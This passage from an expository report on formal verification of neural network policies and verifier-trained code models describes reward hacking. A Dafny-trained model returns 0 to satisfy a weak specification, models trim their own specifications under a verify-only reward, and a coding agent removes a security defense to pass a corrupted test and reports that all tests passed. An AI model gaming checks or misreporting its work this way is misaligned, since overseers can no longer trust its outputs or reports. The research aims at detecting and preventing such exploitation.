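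Properties that must hold in every state are rarer in the competition. In one set of problems, the task is to check whether a learned safety certificate is valid throughout a bounded state space, which is the kind of proof a policy needs. The networks in this set have between about 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the systems they describe have two to six state variables.

The winner's 94% success rate also reflects how people chose the problems. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which enter the main track, and the time limits favor problems that a tool can settle in minutes.

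### Closed-loop proofs

For a policy, a tool also has to follow the system from step to step. It begins with a set of starting states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set. Each set has to be slightly too large so that it misses none of the possible states, and the excess can accumulate. If every step made the set 10% too wide, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps, and would probably include unsafe states that the real system never enters.

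In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a tool that reduces this excess by analyzing the network and the physical system together. They tried it on a standard set of twelve problems. The specification was false in four of them, and the table shows the other eight.

| Task | State variables | Time steps | Time for CLIPPER to prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
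| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 seconds |
| TORA (damping an oscillating cart) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 seconds |
| Navigation, first network | 4 | 30 | 865 seconds |
| Navigation, second network | 4 | 30 | 106 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof |

None of the five other tools in the comparison solved the last two problems either. An earlier tool of the same type had taken more than an hour on the unicycle, so the tools are improving quickly. But the largest systems that any tool in this comparison proved safe have six state variables, and the proofs cover at most 50 steps. An inductive invariant, if one could be found, would prove safety for runs of any length.

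### Are large networks intractable?

Critics such as Hatfield-Dodds object that nobody can reason about the weights of a large network. This objection has a mathematical basis, since Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. Proving that no counterexample exists is at least as hard, and most computer scientists expect that in some cases where none exists, there is no short proof of this.

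The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex examined an average of about 37,000 case splits per network, out of 2^300 possible combinations. More computing power also helps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two graphics processors and cut peak memory use by more than a third on wide networks, without loosening the bounds. But in the more thorough kind of search, other data that the tool stores for each unit took up most of the memory.

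Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. It concludes that proofs are practical only for sets of inputs with structure the verifier can use, such as all strings that match a certain pattern.

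*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) shows how limited the results still are at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It verifies one behavior, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of inputs. The proof covers a component that the researchers built and added to the model, and they found a counterexample outside the declared set.

### What automated proof changes

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that can do this may also be able to verify a safe cart policy, but it cannot prove a policy safe if the policy has even one unsafe state, because the safety theorem is then false. For the same reason, no theorem prover could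 have verified the 778 navigation policies that failed. Even when a network is safe, the shortest proof of its safety may be too long for any prover to write down if that safety depends on millions of unrelated numerical coincidences.

AI can help more when there is a reason why the policy is safe. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that language models are well suited to proposing invariants, because a checker will reject any that fail. Language models can also write the verification tools. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

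### The cost of a detailed world model

Even if the network is tractable, its environment may be too complicated to verify. If each variable has 100 possible values, a model with six variables has 10^12 states and one with twelve has 10^24. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists producing correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment as a current challenge for verification.

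Developers can simplify the model without invalidating the proof by allowing more behavior than the detailed version does, but the resulting policy is more cautious.

A simulator can run a detailed model of tires, loads and sensor noise that no verifier can handle. If developers leave out such details to make a proof possible, they need both the proof, which covers every state of the simplified model, and simulation tests, which cover a few states of the detailed one.

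### Checking each output

Developers can let a policy of any size propose an action or plan and check it before the system carries it out, rather than prove something about the network itself. The recoverability checks for aircraft worked this way. This is easier because the checker starts from the current state and does not need to know how the network made its choice.

Developers give up any assurance beforehand that the policy will propose something acceptable. If a cart's network suggests an unsafe move in a tenth of the states the cart visits, the checker will keep the cart safe, but the cart may spend much of its time stopped. The check also has to finish before the system needs to act. CLIPPER's analysis took half a second for cruise control but more than 14 minutes for one of the navigation networks, which would be far too slow for a moving robot.

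### Training a policy to be verifiable

Certified training lowers a proven upper bound on violations while the network is learning. This makes the later proof easier but tends to make the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that classify small photographs into ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proved the network classifies correctly under every permitted change to the pixels.

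| Network | Largest permitted change to a pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Requiring protection against changes four times as large reduced the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. At the smaller limit, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one but harder to verify. These networks are image classifiers, and a policy with a few physical inputs may lose much less.

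Developers can also make a controller easier to verify by rounding its network's inputs to points on a grid, as Bak and Tran did. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, so developers can check it by running it on the rounded inputs, whatever its size or structure. Bak and Tran expect rounding to make the controller slightly worse in most cases. The method is practical only for systems with few inputs, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

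### Overriding the policy with a simpler controller

A third possibility is to prove a simple controller safe and let it override the network. The highway study did this for its crash-prone network. A monitor derived from the proof overrides the network whenever the network's action is unsafe, and the combined system provably avoids the crashes. The difficult proof is done once, in advance, so the monitor only evaluates a formula at each step. It can supervise a network far too large to verify.

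The guarantee applies only to the combined system, so the network is as dangerous as before if somebody removes the monitor or feeds it bad sensor readings. The approach also requires a fallback that is safe whenever it may have to take over, and it is hard to say what would correspond to braking for a system that gives medical advice. The simple controller limits performance because it has to intervene whenever its own proof no longer covers the network's choice, even if a more sophisticated argument would show that the choice was safe.

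### Floating-point errors

Even a completed proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verifiers model the arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each calculation. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because rounding the sum drops the 1. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds its numbers.

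Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and could not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They developed an efficient search for inputs that violate a supposedly proved property, and used it successfully on a trained image network. They also constructed networks that cause another type of verifier to give wrong results.

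These were deliberate attacks, so they do not show that ordinary training would produce such failures. But if a policy scores better by approaching the limit of a specification, optimization may leave very little margin for rounding. Suppose the warehouse cart cuts the corner whenever its network's output exceeds 0.5, and rounding can add 0.001 to that output. Proving that the exact output never exceeds 0.5 is then not enough, so the proof must establish a stricter limit, such as 0.49.

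*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should establish bounds for the network as deployed, but instead establish them for the full-precision model. The problem also affects the competition, whose earlier rules could count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other found a counterexample within the permitted numerical tolerance. The organizers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues concede that an input very close to the boundary may still violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

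Tests run on the hardware and software that developers will deploy have an advantage here, because their results include the actual rounding. A verifier can also account for rounding by analyzing the program that implements the network, but this is much harder. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what the best software verifiers can handle.

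## Whether policies exploit specifications they are proved to meet

In most of the verification studies described so far, researchers ran the verifier only after training the network, so training could not have taught the network to exploit the specification. More direct evidence comes from code generation, where several teams have trained language models with a formal verifier as the source of reward. The program the model writes corresponds to the cart's policy, and the formal conditions on that program correspond to the clearance rule.

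### Training against the Dafny verifier

Dafny is a programming language in which each program comes with formal conditions on its inputs and results. Dafny translates the program and its conditions into logical formulas that hold only if every permitted input leads to an acceptable result. An automatic solver then tries to prove these formulas, and the program passes only if the solver succeeds.

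In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used Dafny to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each of the 618 training tasks had an English description, formal conditions and an empty method for the model to fill in. The model wrote eight programs per task. A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Training made the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above the average for their group of eight.

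On 265 held-out tasks, the average score rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%, then fell to 53.9% by the end of training. Because programs that compile but fail verification earn a little credit, Dafny must have verified between 53% and 58% of the programs at the peak.

This looked like rapid progress until Tan read some of the programs. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its formal conditions required only that the answer not be negative. The model solved it in one line:

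```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>)
    returns (result: int)       // inputs and output
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)  // condition on the inputs
  ensures result >= 0           // the only condition on the answer
{
  result := 0;                  // everything the model wrote
}
```

The proof is valid, because zero is never negative, but the program ignores its inputs and does not solve the packing problem.

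Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its conditions mentioned a helper function that calculated this area, so the model called that function. The resulting program is correct for every input and is a problem only for training, because the model earns full marks without learning to write the calculation. The cowbell program is more like the cart whose load hits the shelf, because it meets its specification but is still wrong.

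In the earlier argument about S and T, the optimizer picks an unsafe policy because it scores higher than every safe one. The trivial program had no such advantage, since a genuine packing program would also have scored 1, but it was much easier to find. Suppose seven of the eight attempts at the cowbell task are serious programs that compile but fail verification, scoring 0.1 each, and the eighth returns 0 and scores 1. The average is about 0.21, so training favors the trivial program and discourages the other seven. An optimizer can therefore exploit a weak specification even when a correct program would score just as high.

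Tan inspected only five held-out tasks, the ones whose solutions the software had logged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from weak conditions. On those tasks, the amount of code the model added fell quickly during training, and its answers settled into nearly fixed forms. This fits the explanation that the conditions were weak, although a short program is sometimes the right one.

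### Weak specifications, altered specifications and unsound checkers

One of three reasons a wrong program can pass a verifier is that the specification is too weak, as in the cowbell task. The proof is then valid, but the theorem leaves out something people wanted. A better verifier would still accept the program.

The model may instead alter the specification or skip the check. It could replace the condition on the answer with one that is always true, exclude the difficult inputs, or tell Dafny to assume something false. Any conclusion follows from a false assumption, so Dafny would then accept any later claim. In each case, the original theorem remains unproved. Software can usually detect this by comparing the submitted conditions with the original ones and searching for forbidden commands. Tan's scoring included both checks and gave such programs 0, so the cowbell program did not pass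 this way.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar audit into a more detailed reward. A fully verified program scores between 2 and 3, and an incomplete proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. One that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing. Under this scoring, a model with 35 billion parameters improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs written by people. Those figures count only programs that passed the audit. The audit confirms that a program meets its given specification, but it cannot detect that the specification was too weak.

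The third possibility is that the verifier is unsound and accepts a false theorem. Floating-point errors can cause this in neural network verifiers, and the remedy is a better checker. Only a weak specification results in a valid proof of the wrong property.

### Filtering out weak specifications

Tan's tasks came from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Language models translated many of them from English or another programming language, and a language model then compared each translation with its source. The team also read a random sample and found a handful of specifications that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were already incomplete in the human-written original. Of the 3,029 initial Dafny tasks, 2,334 passed compilation and quality checks.

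Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade those 2,334 tasks on how faithfully the conditions matched the description, how much of the answer they gave away, and how difficult the task was. 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from the same source as the first experiment. The failure rate overstates the share of bad specifications, because the filter also removed tasks for being too easy. Still, the results suggest that the benchmark's own checks had missed many weak or revealing conditions.

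Scores on the filtered tasks were much lower.

| Tasks | Model size (parameters) | Attempts per task | Before training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 billion | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 7 billion | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered, with the verifier's error messages | 30 billion | Up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The first two rows are average scores, which include credit for programs that only compile. The last row is the share of tasks solved within four attempts.

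Tan's summary of the later progress, a rise from 9.7% to 31.1% on the refined benchmark, compares the final results of two different systems. The second used a model about four times as large, gave it up to four attempts and showed it why each failed attempt had not verified. That system already solved 5.4% of the tasks before training. The smaller model had also reached 24.7% before it deteriorated, so the two systems' best results are much closer than their final ones. The extra attempts seem to have contributed little directly, since 87 of 90 logged validation runs that ended in a verified program succeeded on the first attempt.

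The lower scores mean that the filtered tasks were harder to pass, but they don't measure how many of the remaining passes still exploited a weak condition. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the verified programs and compare each with its English description.

Filtering also makes training harder. If a model succeeds in 0.3% of its attempts, about 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. When all eight fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from the group. The exploitable tasks probably supplied much of the learning signal in the first experiment.

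In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) filtered training tasks whose reward comes from tests instead of proofs. A language-model agent explored each task's code and judged whether the tests matched the written instructions. With the version of the agent that did best at this, the tests matched the instructions in about 76% of the tasks it approved, and it approved 87% of all the tasks where they matched. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward remains adequate as models improve, because a stronger model finds weaknesses that a weaker one missed. If so, specifications that a small model cannot exploit may still be unsafe for a larger one.

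### Verified programs and withheld tests

One way to look for exploitation is to check whether real performance improves as the number of proofs rises. Ma and colleagues did this with bug reports and feature requests from widely used Python projects. For each issue, the model had to write a small verified program that captured the required behavior and a patch for the actual software. They graded the patch with the project's own tests, which the model never saw.

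Before this training, the model produced a fully verified program for 76.1% of held-out issues and a working patch for 59.6%. So for at least 16.5% of the issues, the program was verified but the patch failed. After training, the best figures were 88.1% and 72.5%, which leaves about the same gap. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the specifications, it would probably have verified more programs without repairing more software.

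This is encouraging, but the reward also depended on how well the patches for the training issues did on their tests, so the model had a direct incentive to repair the software. A reward based on the verifier alone might have had a different effect. The proof also covers the small program and not the patch, so a failed patch may mean that the specification omitted something, or only that the model did not carry the verified behavior over into the real code.

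### Rewarding stronger specifications

Another approach is to train models to write better specifications, but this is awkward to reward because the weakest specification is the easiest to prove.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models existing Dafny programs and asked them to add conditions describing what the programs do. When the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified, the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. As training went on, more of their specifications verified, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. This is a clearer case of exploitation than the cowbell program, because the models themselves weakened the theorems.

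The team responded by adding an extra reward for any specification at least as strong as a reference. To qualify, a specification must accept every input the reference accepts, and its guarantee for those inputs must imply the reference's guarantee. Dafny checks both by proof. In the cart example, suppose the reference only requires the front to stay clear of the shelf. A rule that keeps both the front and the load clear is stronger, so it would qualify.

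The new reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly reduced the share of specifications that verified. On harder programs that combine several functions, the largest model produced verifiable specifications 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

The weakness of this method is that the reference may itself be poor. In Re:Form, a language model wrote the references. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that searches a list for an item and reports whether it found it. The reference required only that the item be in the list whenever the function reports success, so a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added that the function must report success if the item comes first in the list. This made its specification stronger than the reference, so covering the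 rest of the list would not have increased its reward.

SpecRL instead measures a specification's strength by the share of wrong outputs it rejects. It runs the program on a set of inputs, records the outputs, and has a language model propose wrong ones that a weak specification might allow. The reward for a verified specification grows with the share it rejects.

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it might wrongly return 3, 14 or 100. A specification that requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rejects only 3. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects all three. In the search example, the reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs, the one from the Re:Form-style model rejected five, and SpecRL's rejected all eight.

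Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards on a benchmark of long programs not used in training. The table shows the average single-attempt results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Specifications that verified | Wrong outputs rejected | Specifications at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
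| SpecRL | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

SpecRL did better on every measure, but its specifications still failed to reject about three quarters of the wrong outputs. The list of wrong outputs is also finite, so a specification that rejects all of them may have other gaps.

An optimizer can also exploit a list of wrong outputs. In a further experiment that didn't require specifications to verify, a smaller model's specifications rejected 29% of the wrong outputs instead of 22%, but fewer of them were provable than before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects every output, including the right one, would get a perfect score on such a list. SpecRL therefore needs both the proof, which prevents a specification from ruling out what the program does, and the wrong outputs, which discourage specifications that allow too much.

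Neither reward measures whether the program does what people want. SpecRL compares the specification with the program's actual behavior, and for the cowbell program, the strongest possible specification is that the answer is always 0. Similarly, an exact description of how the cart swings its load into the shelf would be a very strong specification of a dangerous policy. These methods can help document a program people already trust, but they cannot supply a requirement that nobody has expressed.

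### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Some specifications require something the task forbids, which is worse than omitting a requirement. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) describe a coding agent that was told to preserve a security defense, although a corrupted test could pass only if the defense was removed. The agent removed it and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work. A language model reads the task's description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. Separately, the model translates the tests into Lean. A third step matches the two translations, and Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. The proof is usually simple. If the specification requires an output of 5 for some input and a test requires 6, no program can meet both.

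The researchers tested SpecGuard on versions of 349 real software tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the descriptions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected the contradiction in 57.0% of the tasks and produced a proof, checked by Lean, for 51.1% of all tasks. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and reached no conclusion on the rest. The detection rate was highest with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 72.8%. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the tasks just by reading them, with a majority vote over five opinions on each, it wrongly cleared 39.8%.

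SpecGuard also reported a conflict in 6.0% of the original tasks, compared with 2.3% for the majority vote. If contradictions are uncommon, most of SpecGuard's warnings could be false. Among 1,000 tasks of which 50 were contradictory, it would correctly flag about 29 and wrongly flag about 57.

A certificate that Lean has checked can still mislead, because the proof is about formal translations of the description and tests, not the originals. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 certificates by hand, 15 from each of four models. They judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Because the sample is small, the true share of faithful certificates could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 93%. The sample came from correct verdicts, so even the spurious certificates supported the right conclusion, though for the wrong reason.

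The researchers also traced the causes of 99 wrong verdicts. Of these, 69% came from matching the two translations, 20% from the specification and 8% from the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. This supports Dickson's argument that the greatest difficulties arise before anyone tries to prove the theorem.

The difficulty depends heavily on the task. On 187 competition-style problems with human-written specifications, Lean proved 180 of the generated specifications equivalent to the human ones. Large software projects were much harder, especially when a test depended on an elaborate setup. Of 22 real contradictions collected from public software projects, SpecGuard found nine, eight with certificates. It cleared one and reached no conclusion on the other twelve.

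However, SpecGuard would not have caught the cowbell problem. A correct packing program meets both the task's description and the requirement that the answer not be negative, so there is no contradiction to prove. The same is true of a clearance rule that covers only the front of the cart. Searching for disagreements between two drafts of a specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, is better suited to finding such omissions.

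### Synthesized robot controllers

Comparable evidence from control and robotics is scarce. Most of it comes from synthesis tools, which construct a controller that provably meets a specification. These tools accept any controller that meets the specification and do not maximize a reward, so their results can show that loopholes lead to bad controllers but not whether stronger optimization would make the controllers worse.

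The robot that Majumdar and colleagues describe, which parks in the other robot's corner, can also avoid its task by blocking the middle passage. If the other robot does not move at the start, the first one drives into the passage and stays there, which again prevents the other robot from visiting both its corners. The usual specification language for these tools cannot express the team's remedy, because it can only state conditions on what happens during a run, not on what remains possible for the other robot.

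In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in controllers that choose a robot's next action after each success or failure. They tried several ways of specifying how the robot should retry failed actions, in settings that included a simulated mobile robot and a quadcopter. One formulation could produce controllers that provably met their specifications but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their remedy is a program that checks the finished controller for such cycles before anyone runs it. This works because the controllers have a limited number of states and the designers can say which of them count as reaching the goal.

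*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a different kind of failure, caused by an error in the world model rather than by a controller exploiting its specification. The designers wrongly assumed that the distance sensor would read clear after the robot turned. They inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong, but when they ran it, the forklift turned in a corner of the room, faced another wall and stopped.
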